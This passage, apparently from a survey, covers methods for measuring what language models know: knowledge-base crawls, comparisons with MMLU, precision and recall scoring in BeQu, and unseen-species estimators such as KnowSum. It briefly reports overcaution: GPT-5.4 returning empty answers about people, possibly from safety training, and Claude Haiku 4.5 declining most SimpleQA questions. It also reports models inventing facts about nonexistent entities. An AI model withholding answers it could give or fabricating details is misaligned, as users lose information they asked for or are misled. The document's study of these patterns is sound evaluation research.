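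The new rule therefore explains the collapse in refuted claims, but not the drop in supported claims from 74.7% to 68.4% in the random sample. That drop most likely happened because the sample was drawn from a different set of articles. GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia grew from about 740,000 articles to a million between the two versions, and the later articles tend to be further from the starting point, where Wikipedia has less information.

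### The comparison with MMLU

Ghosh and colleagues compare GPT-4.1's 75% accuracy in the knowledge base with its 90.2% on MMLU. Saeed and Razniewski report that GPT-5-mini's 68.4% accuracy is more than 21 points below its MMLU score, and present the gap as evidence that availability bias is a major distortion. They write on their project page that benchmarks overstate reliability because evaluators test only what they thought to ask. But the gap has several other explanations.

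The comparison for GPT-5-mini uses a figure of about 90% for leading models in general, not that model's own MMLU score. The comparison for GPT-4.1 does use its own score, 90.2%, but this falls to about 87% after correcting for blind guessing. MMLU is also a different task from recalling facts unaided, because it is multiple-choice and includes reasoning questions.

The two percentages also measure different things. MMLU's designers choose the questions, and a model loses a mark for any answer it does not know. In an extraction, the model chooses what to state, so the percentage measures its precision, which can be high even if the model knows little. The two figures could therefore differ even if they covered the same subjects.

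Some of the errors come from processing GPT-4.1's output. Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 triples that they could not verify as correct. In 32 of them, the object was wrong. For example, one triple named William McKinley, a 19th-century congressman and later president, as the current representative of Ohio's 7th district. Nine had a subject that was invented, ambiguous or very obscure.

The other nine had a strange relation, probably because the program had merged relations with similar names. In one, the television series *Connections* is linked to its IMDb identifier, tt0078588, by the relation "hasMethod". If these proportions hold for the whole knowledge base, merging accounts for about 4.5 of the 25 percentage points between its accuracy and 100%.

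The breakdown by topic is a more direct test of availability bias. If GPT-4.1 does well on MMLU because the designers happened to choose topics it knows well, its triples should be more accurate on those topics than on others. Ghosh and colleagues give these shares of true triples:

| Topic | True |
|---|---|
| Locations | 75.7% |
| Persons | 74.2% |
| Politics | 72.7% |
| Organizations | 72.2% |
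| Science | 70.6% |
| Business | 68.9% |
| Sports | 67.5% |

Science is the topic closest to MMLU, yet GPT-4.1 was less accurate on it than on people and places. No mixture of these seven topics could average more than 75.7%, so choosing differently among them could not bring the average close to 90.2%. The test is imperfect because the science triples concern named entities, while MMLU's science questions mostly concern principles. Still, it suggests that most of the gap comes from the difference between the tasks rather than the designers' choice of topics.

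For GPT-5-mini, most of the gap comes from missing evidence. Wikipedia refuted only 1.2% of the model's claims and left 30.5% unverifiable, so the true share could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. It would exceed 90% if more than about 71% of the unverifiable claims were true. In a shorter paper about the LLMpedia website, Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that their evidence cannot distinguish obscure knowledge from plausible invention.

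One of GPT-5-mini's articles is about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a society for language-processing researchers. Wikipedia supported four of the article's ten claims, but the other six could not be verified there. Saeed and Razniewski found support for five of those six on other websites.

The true error rate, however, is almost certainly higher than 1.2%. An invented detail about a minor subject usually contradicts nothing in a short Wikipedia article, so it ends up among the unverifiable claims, and nobody knows how many of those are false.

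Saeed and Razniewski call the contrast between 1.2% and 30.5% "the signature of availability bias", but that contrast is better evidence of what Wikipedia omits than of what MMLU omits. If GPT-5-mini had written only about subjects that Wikipedia covers in great detail, few of its claims would have been unverifiable, but MMLU would still have had no questions about most of them.

### Is a model less accurate where nobody asks?

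GPT-4.1's results count against the simplest way a model's untested knowledge could differ from its tested knowledge, which is by containing more errors. Ghosh and colleagues checked every triple at the starting point, Vannevar Bush, and 100 triples at each distance from it. They found fewer entities in Wikidata at greater distances, but the share of true triples stayed about the same. With 100 triples, each figure has a standard error of about four points, so they could have missed a slight decline but not a steep one.

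GPT-5-mini's share of supported claims fell from 94.0% at one hop to 56.0% at six, which seems to conflict with the GPT-4.1 results, but the decline probably reflects Wikipedia's coverage more than GPT-5-mini's accuracy. The refuted share did not rise, and the judge checked GPT-5-mini's claims against a single Wikipedia article, which is likely to be short if the subject is obscure. For GPT-4.1, the judge received search results for each triple.

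GPT-4.1's accuracy held up, while GPT-4 did much worse on obscure entities than on popular ones in Head-to-Tail. The results differ because GPT-4.1 chose which facts to state, whereas Sun and colleagues chose the facts in Head-to-Tail. Suppose a model makes 40 statements about Paris and four about a village, and three quarters of each set are true. Its precision is the same for both, but it will fail most questions that someone else writes about the village.

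Recall may thus differ a good deal between what a fixed question set covers and what it misses, even if precision does not. A crawl cannot settle this, because it collects only what the model states and does not show what the model left out.

### Can one score predict the rest?

Even if models do worse on the facts that benchmarks omit, a benchmark could still be a good guide to those facts if the models that do best on it also do best on everything else. There is considerable evidence of this pattern. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found that a few underlying factors captured most of the structure in 60 models' results on 44 benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single factor accounts for 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, including MMLU. *BenchScope* (2026) cites several similar findings, including that a small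 subset of a benchmark's questions can predict the full score well.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It then hid some of the scores and predicted them from the others. Half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the real score.

Each hidden score came from a test that played no part in the prediction for that model, and the predictions still worked fairly well. All 133 tests are benchmarks, so their correlations do not directly concern facts that nobody has asked about. Still, it would be surprising if the predictions failed completely for everything that nobody has yet turned into a test.

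The case that fixed question sets systematically miss knowledge is stronger for facts unlike anything in existing benchmarks, such as the hobbies of little-known people. Of the five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, two test mathematics, one programming and one difficult science, so their strong correlation with MMLU is weak evidence about how well models recall obscure facts.

Much of the correlation also comes from comparing very large models with very small ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.64 between subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult problems that mostly test reasoning. After a correction for model size, the average fell to 0.48, and some pairs of subtasks became slightly negatively correlated.

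To see what these figures mean for a leaderboard, suppose that scores on two tests follow a normal distribution with correlation *r*. The probability that the model ahead on one test is also ahead on the other is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of 0.64 gives about 72%, and a correlation of 0.48 gives about 66%. Tossing a coin would give 50%. A lead on one subtask is therefore only a modest sign of a lead on another when the models are of similar size. Scores on whole benchmarks are usually steadier than scores on subtasks, so they should do better than this.

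LLMpedia provides a small test of whether model rankings hold for subjects that no designer chose. On subjects that all three models had written about, evidence supported 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims, 85.8% of DeepSeek's and 79.1% of Llama's. On random samples of each model's own subjects, the figures were 78.6%, 77.6% and 64.5%. The ranking stayed the same, but GPT-5-mini's lead over DeepSeek shrank from 2.8 points to 1.0.

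Giordano and Razniewski found something similar when they compared three models on ten kinds of entity. Llama 4 Scout came last on all ten. GPT-5.4 beat DeepSeek V3.2 on seven, but lost on animals, plants and scientific concepts. The ranking of two models seems to hold across topics when the difference between them is large, but may change when it is smaller.

Even a perfect correlation would show only the order of the models. If every model scored exactly 40 points lower on questions about villages than on MMLU, the correlation between the two would be 1, but the MMLU scores alone would not show the 40-point gap.

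### Does it matter what a benchmark misses?

Another objection is that benchmarks do miss a lot, but that this is not a fault. On this view, nobody needs a model to recite the file names of 32,443 signatures. A benchmark should cover what users ask, and a representative sample of their questions is enough.

That is a good defence of benchmarks drawn from user queries, but most well-known benchmarks, including MMLU and SimpleQA, use questions from other sources. These may omit obscure knowledge and also fail to represent what users ask.

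Users also ask for longer texts. Someone planning a trip may ask for a page about a town, and the model decides which facts to include. A log of user queries would contain the request but not the dozens of statements in the model's response. Saeed and Razniewski give this as a reason for studying whole articles, since people mostly read models' output as prose. A benchmark that aims to cover what users need would therefore have to check some facts that no user specifically asked for.

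Some people, such as privacy auditors, have reasons to care about everything a model holds, whether or not users ask for it. Ghosh and colleagues searched GPTKB v1.5 for sensitive details that GPT-4.1 had retained about individuals. They found a religion for 81,675 people and a sexual orientation for 4,594, mostly where the detail was relevant to the person's public role, as with bishops or gay-rights activists. They found only two phone numbers and no home addresses.

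Ghosh and colleagues add that this does not guarantee privacy, since a crawl does not try to extract information that a model withholds. But crawling was still more informative than asking directly. When they asked ChatGPT how many individual people it knew, it replied that it did not "know" any, whereas GPTKB v1.5 contains 1.2 million.

### Which conclusion survives

The evidence doesn't support the claim that fixed question sets overstate models' accuracy. GPT-4.1's accuracy did not fall as it moved away from well-known entities, and the gaps between the extractions and MMLU have other plausible causes. The evidence also doesn't show that leaderboards usually rank models incorrectly, although close rankings may well change with the topic.

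We can still conclude, more narrowly, that we cannot infer from a benchmark score how much a model knows outside the benchmark's sampling frame, what that knowledge is about, or which false beliefs come with it. For GPT-4.1, a benchmark based on Wikidata probably misses knowledge of more than a million real entities. This limit matters to anyone who wants to know what a particular model believes, though someone choosing between two models of very different ability can often ignore it.

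Testing the stronger claim about accuracy would require holding the task constant. Researchers could write short questions about entities in Wikidata and about verifiable entities missing from it, using the same relations and grading for both. The facts would have to come from independent sources rather than from the model's own statements, since a model has an advantage on facts it has already produced. If several models did much worse on the missing entities, or ranked differently on them, the difference would be hard to attribute to the question format.

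## Scoring open-ended answers for accuracy and coverage

A crawl can measure only precision. To measure recall as well, researchers need a list of facts from an independent source and a way to compare it with the model's text. They first developed ways to check free text and later added the list of facts.

### Checking a text claim by claim

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) prompted models with "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name of one of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and other annotators checked these against English Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its atomic facts that Wikipedia supports. The ChatGPT of early 2023 averaged 58.3%. Checking one biography cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version of the process.

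FActScore measures precision but not recall, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, a biography of Mary I of England includes her removal from the line of succession but omits how she regained her place and became queen, and this omission does not lower the score. Declining to answer does not lower the score either, because the average covers only the people a model wrote about. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the time. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B both scored around 40%, although Alpaca gave about 17 facts per biography and Vicuna about 46.

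LongFact extends the method beyond biographies, with 2,280 prompts on 38 topics. A program called SAFE checks each claim with Google searches. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE also extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number". The paper's method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could plausibly confirm or refute.

According to Giordano and Razniewski, none of these three methods measures recall. LongFact and VeriScore do report a figure called recall, but it only counts claims. If a response contains *S* supported claims and the evaluator sets a target of *K*, then

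recall at *K* = min(*S*/*K*, 1).

A response with 48 supported claims has a recall of 75% if the target, *K*, is 64 and 27% if *K* is 178. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's F1 score on LongFact fell from 95.0 to 66.4 when *K* rose from 64 to 178. In VeriScore, *K* is the median number of claims that the tested models made, so adding a few models that make many claims can lower the other models' recall. Recall also counts claims without weighing their importance, so a biography of Mary I could reach any target without mentioning that she became queen.

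LongFact's designers used a number instead of a list of facts because they thought it impossible in most cases to list every claim that an ideal response should include, according to *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025). Later researchers accepted incomplete lists. *VeriFact* (2025) introduced a benchmark with reference facts for 1,096 prompts. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) extracted reference facts from retrieved documents and gave more weight to the important ones.

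Comparing a response with such a list can be difficult because, as *LongRecall* (2025) points out, several statements may entail a fact together. If a response contains the statements that Dante was born in Florence and that Florence is in Tuscany, it covers the fact that he was born in Tuscany, though neither statement does so alone. A program that compares statements one by one would miss that fact.

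### How BeQu works

Giordano and Razniewski ask a model for everything it knows about an entity and apply both measures to its answer, which they call open knowledge evaluation. Their benchmark, BeQu (short for "Beyond Questions"), contains the 10,000 filtered Wikipedia entities described earlier. The main experiments use a random 500 of them.

For each entity, they collected the full Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Llama 4 Scout extracted reference triples from the article and from the search engine's snippets of the web documents. This gave an average of 110 triples per entity, about 17 from Wikipedia and 94 from the snippets. They also split the full texts into passages of at most 500 characters, which serve as evidence for checking the models' answers.

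The model under test gets the GPTKB prompt, which asks for all facts about the entity as triples. A second model, Gemma 4 26B, then acts as judge in two directions. To measure precision, a program retrieves the ten passages most relevant to one of the model's triples, and the judge decides whether they entail it, contradict it or do neither ("neutral"). To measure recall, the judge gets one reference triple and the model's whole list for that entity, and decides in the same way whether the list entails the reference triple. The scores are

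precision = model's triples judged entailed / model's triples judged,

recall = reference triples judged entailed / reference triples judged.

F1 is again the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A neutral verdict counts against the model just as a contradiction does. An empty answer contains no triples that could lower precision, but it lowers recall because it covers none of the reference triples. A model therefore cannot raise its score simply by declining to answer whenever it is unsure, as it can with FActScore.

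The judge checks 1,000 triples in each direction to keep the cost down. A program picks an entity at random and then one of its triples, so entities with long lists don't dominate the result.

Giordano and Razniewski illustrate the method with the Donald L. Conner House, using only the reference triples from Wikipedia. These include its architect, address, construction year and listing on the US National Register of Historic Places. In a preliminary run, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave all four. Claude Opus 4.6 gave only five triples and left out the architect, construction date and address. GPT-5.4 gave the wrong architect, Bruce Goff, and the wrong location, Norman, Cleveland County, Oklahoma. On these four facts, recall would be 100% for Gemini, at most 50% for GPT-5.4 and at most 25% for Claude.

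Claude's omissions do not affect its precision, while GPT-5.4 loses marks for the architect and again for the location. Norman is in Cleveland County, Oklahoma, so one mistake about the town can produce several false triples. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) criticises precision and recall in general for treating an answer as a flat list of independent facts.

### Results for 20 models

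Giordano and Razniewski ran 20 models five times each in September and October 2026. These are the averages for eight of them:

| Model | Triples per entity | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45 | 64.0% | 34.9% | 0.452 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 84.4% | 26.4% | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 88.7% | 25.0% | 0.390 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 55.1% | 24.6% | 0.340 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 88.7% | 14.0% | 0.24 |
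| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 77.4% | 12.4% | 0.213 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 4 | 92.8% | 8.9% | 0.162 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16 | 27.6% | 5.6% | 0.093 |

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest F1 score of the 20 models and Gemma 3 4B the lowest. No model's recall exceeded 35%, while precision reached 92.8%. Giordano and Razniewski conclude that omissions limit the models more than errors do.

Longer answers did not reliably score higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro covered about as much of the reference material as DeepSeek V3.2 with roughly a third as many triples. Model size was more closely related to score. Among the ten models with published weights, F1 had a correlation of 0.81 with the logarithm of parameter count.

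The F1 ranking depends mostly on recall, because the harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. Raising GPT-5.4's precision by 15.6 points, to 100%, would increase its F1 score only from 0.402 to 0.418. Raising its recall by the same amount would increase the score to 0.561. Gemini 3 Flash can therefore rank first even though more than a third of its triples lacked supporting evidence. Precision is a more useful measure for someone who cares mainly about avoiding errors.

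BeQu also finds false beliefs without anyone having to guess them in advance. Across the 20 models, the evidence contradicted 11.5% of the triples the judge checked, and another 24.2% were neutral. In one contradicted triple, a model gave 1977 as the birth year of the cinematographer Robbie Ryan, who was born in 1970 according to Wikipedia.

### Comparison with a fixed question set

The closest comparison is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a fixed set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. In an earlier version of its rankings, Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 56% of the questions correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 55% and Gemini 3 Flash 54%. The last two are also among BeQu's 20 models, and both are in its top three. They are only one point apart on *AA-Omniscience*, but Gemini 3 Flash leads by almost ten points in recall on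 BeQu.

Artificial Analysis also publishes an index that deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on this index with 33 and Claude Opus 4.6 came third with 14, while Gemini 3 Flash was not in the top three. On BeQu, Gemini 3 Flash has a higher F1 score than either. The rankings may differ as much because of how each score penalises errors as because of the use of fixed questions. Three models are too few to show how well the two rankings agree in general.

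Newer models have since overtaken these. Artificial Analysis now ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy, but BeQu's main ranking of 20 models does not include it. The newest OpenAI model that Giordano and Razniewski report on is GPT-5.5, which scored 0.443 in a smaller experiment with 200 entities.

### People, events and things that do not exist

In a separate experiment, Giordano and Razniewski tested three models on 100 entities from each of ten domains. All three did best on events and worst on people. GPT-5.4's F1 score was 0.542 for events and 0.232 for people, where its precision was 81.6% and its recall 13.5%. It returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people, but for no more than 16 entities in any other domain.

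Giordano and Razniewski suspect that GPT-5.4 deliberately withholds answers about people, possibly because of safety training. The empty lists explain much of its lower recall on people. If they contributed nothing to recall, GPT-5.4's recall on the other 68 people was about 20%, similar to its overall recall on artifacts (20.0%) and locations (20.7%).

But people also seem to be harder subjects in general. DeepSeek V3.2's precision was only 35.3% for people, its lowest in any domain, and 49.5% of its triples about them were neutral. The prompt tells models to return an empty list if they do not know the subject, so some of GPT-5.4's empty answers may have followed that instruction. The scores cannot show whether an empty answer reflects ignorance, caution or a policy about private individuals.

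DeepSeek V3.2 also described 43 of the 100 invented names mentioned earlier. It produced 1,944 triples for those 43, or about 45 each, compared with an average of 37 for real entities in the main experiment. A long answer from DeepSeek is therefore not evidence that the subject exists.

Llama 4 Scout responded to invented names more often than to real ones. It described 91 of the 100 invented entities, but in the main experiment it produced triples for, on average, at most 341 of the 500 real entities (68%). The wording of the invented names may have contributed to this difference. A model can easily infer that the "International Airport of Andorra" is an airport in Andorra, but it can infer much less from the name of an obscure real person.

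The main F1 scores do not include made-up claims about subjects that do not exist, so a model that readily produces such claims can still do well on BeQu.

### What the reference corpus leaves out

BeQu measures recall against a list of reference triples that Giordano and Razniewski compiled before testing any model. Although BeQu has no list of questions, each triple works much like a question. A model that knows a great deal about an entity's hobbies gets no recall credit for that knowledge if the reference triples do not mention hobbies. Precision is less restrictive because the model chooses what to say, but a true statement still counts against it if the evidence does not support the statement.

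The choice of entities affects the scores too. The minimum article length and minimum number of Wikidata statements exclude the many real but undocumented entities that the crawls found. Even among the remaining entities, GPT-5.4's recall was 24.2% for the 62% with fewer than 20 Wikidata statements, 28.5% for the 33% with between 20 and 49, and 38.7% for the 5% with 50 or more.

Weighting the three figures by group size gives an average of 26.3%, almost exactly GPT-5.4's recall in the main experiment. Equal weights, as in Head-to-Tail, would give 30.5%. Recall might well have been lower if Giordano and Razniewski had included entities with fewer than ten statements.

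They also tested how much the 20 web documents cover. For 100 entities, they expanded the collection to as many as 200 documents and had a language model judge which extracted triples added something new. The first 20 documents contained 55% of the information in 50 documents and 41% of that in 200.

A larger collection would probably raise precision, because it would support some neutral triples. If every neutral triple were true, precision would reach its maximum of 93% for GPT-5.4, 91% for Gemini 3 Flash and 86% for DeepSeek V3.2, and the gap between GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek would shrink from 29 points to 8.

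Giordano and Razniewski argue that rankings remain robust because every model is scored against the same corpus. This is true of large differences between models, but a thin corpus affects models unequally, since a model that states more obscure facts will have more of them marked neutral.

Recall, by contrast, could fall. If the other 59% of the information in 200 documents consists of details so obscure that GPT-5.4 states none of them, counting them would lower its recall from 26.4% to about 11%. Its recall would stay the same if the model covered those details as well as it covers the current ones.

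Measured precision can depend strongly on the evidence used to check claims. Jafari and colleagues tested models on the same 183 people as Min and colleagues. Both studies checked claims against Wikipedia, but Jafari and colleagues used a language model as the judge and gave it only the passages their program retrieved. GPT-4o-mini scored 13.3%, compared with 58.3% for the older ChatGPT when annotators did the checking. GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to have been that much worse. For every model, the most common verdict was that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted a claim, so the low score probably reflects missing evidence more than false claims.

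### Noise in the reference and errors by the judge

To test the judge, Giordano and Razniewski submitted the reference triples as if a model had produced them. For triples from Wikipedia, precision was 91.5%. When they swapped in objects from other entities' triples, so that almost all the statements were false, precision fell to 2.2%, which shows that the judge is good at rejecting plain falsehoods.

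Precision over all the reference triples, including those from the web, was only 64.1%. Giordano and Razniewski attribute this mainly to retrieval that missed the right passage and to web triples that were noisy or off-topic. A model that reproduced the reference list exactly would therefore have lower precision than GPT-5 Nano, which outputs a few prominent facts that many passages support.

Noisy triples also lower recall, since no model should be expected to state them. If all the triples that failed the check were noisy and Gemini 3 Flash stated none of them, its recall on the rest would be 34.9 / 64.1, or about 54%. The true figure is probably between 35% and 54%, because some of the failed triples were correct but retrieval missed the evidence.

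The list also seems to contain many repeated or overlapping facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 13 triples per entity covered about a quarter of the 110 reference triples, or roughly 27, so each must have matched about two on average. If five websites give someone's date of birth, that date may count five times, which favours models that begin with the best-known facts.

Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 84 of 100 precision verdicts and 75 of 100 recall verdicts. Some disagreements would not change a score, such as when the reviewer chose "neutral" and the judge chose "contradicted". In one case that would, a model described the Ramal de Braga in Portugal as a railway line and listed its connections, operator and length, but the judge gave no credit for the reference fact that it is a branch line. Giordano and Razniewski found that the judge sometimes required nearly the same wording as the reference,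 so the recall scores are probably somewhat too low.

The two versions of BeQu show how much the choice of judge and the number of entities can affect the conclusions. In the May 2026 version, Giordano and Razniewski used Llama 4 Scout as the judge and tested 200 entities. Kimi K2.5 ranked second, and nine combinations of models and reasoning settings scored between 0.400 and 0.484, which suggested that reasoning made almost no difference. In the later version, which used a different judge and more entities, Kimi K2.5 ranked fourth, and the same kind of comparison produced scores from 0.286 to 0.438. GPT-5.4 also returned nothing for all ten invented names in the May version, but responded to 22% of such names in the later one. A model with that response rate would still have about an 8% chance of returning nothing for all ten names.

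### Why low recall does not show missing knowledge

The wide range in the later version comes mainly from Claude Opus 4.6. At its low reasoning setting, it left 90 of the 500 entities empty and produced an average of 11 triples per entity. At the high setting, it left 15 empty and produced an average of 23. Recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, although the weights, and therefore the facts encoded in them, were the same.

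Some of the additional triples could have been lucky guesses, since precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. But a rough calculation suggests the evidence supported about 70% of the additional triples. Most of what Claude left out at the low setting was therefore probably unexpressed knowledge.

For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, raising the reasoning setting from low to high changed F1 by no more than 0.03. Turning reasoning off may matter more. In the experiments with reasoning off, GPT-5.4's precision was about 71%, compared with 83.5% at the low setting, while its recall was about the same.

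The prompt format also changes how many triples a model produces. Llama 4 Scout produced 6 triples per entity with the GPTKB prompt and 74 with Cohen and colleagues' procedure, which prompts for each relation separately. With the second method, recall roughly doubled, from about 6% to 13%, but precision fell from 51.7% to 43.9%.

When Giordano and Razniewski restricted GPT-5.4 to a list of predicates from Schema.org, a standard vocabulary for describing things on web pages, its precision rose from 70.9% to 83.9%, but its recall fell from about 25% to 11.7%. A researcher who saw only the lower recall figure might underestimate GPT-5.4's knowledge by about half.

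Asking for more facts helped only up to a point. When the GPTKB prompt suggested 5 to 10 facts for popular subjects and one for obscure ones, GPT-5.4's recall was 20.7%. With 33 to 66 facts for popular subjects and 3 to 7 for obscure ones, it was 27.9%. When the prompt suggested 50 to 100 and 5 to 10, the average answer had 24 triples, and doubling those numbers only increased it to 26. GPT-5.4 may have run out of facts, or it may tend to write lists of a certain length whatever number the prompt suggests.

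In the experiment with 200 entities, F1 fell from 0.417 for GPT-5.1 to 0.234 for GPT-5.2, mainly because recall dropped. GPT-5.2 also had the highest precision of the nine OpenAI models tested, at 87.7%. As Giordano and Razniewski suggest, GPT-5.2 was probably more cautious about what it stated. It is unlikely to have lost that much factual knowledge.

This caution also affects answers to short questions. The research organisation Epoch AI ran SimpleQA Verified, the benchmark by Haas and colleagues, without an instruction about declining. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Epoch AI has since added an instruction that discourages models from declining. On BeQu, Claude Haiku's recall was half that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and part of that gap may come from the same caution.

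In the Conner House example, Claude Opus 4.6 may have omitted facts such as the architect's name because it didn't know them, or it may have known them and stopped after five triples. If it named the architect when asked directly, that would show it could state the fact, but a wrong answer wouldn't rule out a correct one under different wording.

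## Estimating the knowledge that sampling has not yet shown

A researcher who asks a model the same open question thousands of times will get many repeated answers and a few new ones. New answers become rarer, but the researcher cannot directly observe how many remain. Ecologists have the same difficulty when they count species from trapped animals, and statisticians call it the unseen-species problem. They usually estimate the number of unseen items from those that have appeared only once or twice.

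### How many words Shakespeare knew

Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, applied this idea to Shakespeare's vocabulary. His known works contain 884,647 words, of which 31,534 are different, counting "girl" and "girls" as two. He used 14,376 of these only once, 4,343 twice and 2,292 three times. He used so many words only once that there must be others he knew but never used. Efron and Thisted asked how many new words would appear if someone discovered more of his work.

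Suppose that a word appears λ times on average in a body of work as long as the known one, and that its uses are random. The probability that it is absent from the known works but appears in *t* times as much new work is

e<sup>−λ</sup>(1 − e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>) = e<sup>−λ</sup>(λ*t* − (λ*t*)²/2! + (λ*t*)³/3! − …).

The probability that it appears exactly *s* times in the known works is e<sup>−λ</sup>λ<sup>*s*</sup>/*s*!, so each term on the right is one of these probabilities multiplied by a power of *t*. Adding up over all words, and using the observed counts in place of the expected ones, gives an estimate of the number of new words:

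*n*<sub>1</sub>*t* − *n*<sub>2</sub>*t*² + *n*<sub>3</sub>*t*³ − …,

where *n*<sub>*s*</sub> is the number of words that appear exactly *s* times. Good and Toulmin published this formula in 1956. For a second body of work as long as the first (*t* = 1), it predicts 14,376 − 4,343 + 2,292 − … = 11,430 new words, with a standard error of 178.

The formula is useless for *t* above 1 because the powers of *t* grow quickly. At *t* = 10, every word that Shakespeare used nine times would add a billion to the estimate. Efron and Thisted used a smoothed version that shrinks the later terms, which reduced the amount added by each of these words to 0.424. The smoothed version predicted 45,188 new words at *t* = 10. An older model by the statistician R. A. Fisher fitted the observed counts extremely well but predicted 57,704.

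Efron and Thisted also worked out the smallest and largest numbers of new words that were compatible with the counts, give or take about one standard deviation:

| New work, as a multiple of the old | Fewest new words | Most new words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,205 | 11,732 |
| 3 | 23,828 | 29,411 |
| 5 | 29,898 | 45,865 |
| 10 | 34,640 | 86,600 |
| 20 | 35,530 | 167,454 |
| Unlimited | 35,554 | No limit |

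They concluded that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 more words. The counts cannot provide an upper limit, because very rare words hardly appear in them. If he had known another million words, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in the known works, only about one of them would have appeared. The estimates also assume that the new work resembles the old, so they would not hold if the new work were all business letters.

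### The chance that the next answer is new

A simpler question is how likely the next item is to be new. I. J. Good worked on it with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. Their answer, now called the Good-Turing estimator, is the number of items seen once divided by the sample size, *n*<sub>1</sub>/*n*. For Shakespeare, this is 14,376 / 884,647, so the next word would have about a 1.6% chance of being new to the collection.

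Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, compare the problem to drawing coloured balls from an urn. The share of balls whose colour has not yet come up is the missing mass, and the rest is the sample's coverage. The missing mass is fairly easy to estimate. According to a guarantee cited in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), 10,000 independent draws put the estimate within about five percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time, whatever the mix of colours in the urn.

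However, the missing mass does not show how many colours are missing. The 1.6% for Shakespeare could be 35,000 rare words or several million even rarer ones.

### KnowSum

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied the smoothed estimator to language models. Their method, KnowSum, has five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question many times, for example to list 20 mathematical theorems.
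2. Check each answer against an outside source and discard the invalid ones.
3. Group answers that mean the same thing, such as "Theorem of Pythagoras" and "Pythagorean theorem".
4. Count how many distinct items appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Estimate from these counts how many new items further answers would contain, and add them to the number already seen.

The estimate in the last step is

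*h*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub> + … + *h*<sub>*k*</sub>*n*<sub>*k*</sub>, with *h*<sub>*s*</sub> = −(−*t*)<sup>*s*</sup> × P(Bin(*k*, 1/(*t* + 1)) ≥ *s*).

Here *n*<sub>*s*</sub> is the number of items that appeared exactly *s* times, and *h*<sub>*s*</sub> is the weight each of them receives. The number of further answers the prediction covers is *t* times the number already collected. The cut-off *k* leaves out items that appeared more than *k* times. Bin(*k*, 1/(*t* + 1)) is the number of successes in *k* independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/(*t* + 1), and P is the probability that this number is at least *s*.

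With *k* = 2 and *t* = 1, the trials are two tosses of a coin. The chance of at least one head is 0.75 and the chance of two is 0.25, so the weights are 0.75 for items seen once and −0.25 for items seen twice. Suppose that two models answer the same question equally often:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct items seen | 100 | 110 |
| Seen once | 40 | 10 |
| Seen twice | 20 | 10 |
| Expected new items | 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 20 = 25 | 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 |
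| Estimated total | 125 | 115 |

B has shown more items, but A has the higher estimated total because so many of its items have appeared only once. A's lead of 10 is about 1.8 standard errors by Efron and Thisted's approximation, so the reversal could be due to chance even in this simple case.

### Theorems and diseases

Li and colleagues asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 theorems and 3,000 times for 50 human diseases. In the theorem prompt, they encouraged variety and rare examples. They accepted a theorem if they found it on Wikipedia, MathSciNet (a database of mathematical publications) or ProofWiki, and a disease if its name closely matched an entry in the Human Disease Ontology, which lists 11,872. They then predicted what 100 times as many answers would yield (*t* = 100).

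| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen | Diseases seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% | 1,777 | 7,564 | 23% |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% | 1,374 | 3,002 | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% | 523 | 706 | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 63% | 859 | 1,276 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% | 589 | 1,096 | 54% |
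| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% | 763 | 763 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 61% | 193 | 752 | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% | 213 | 686 | 31% |
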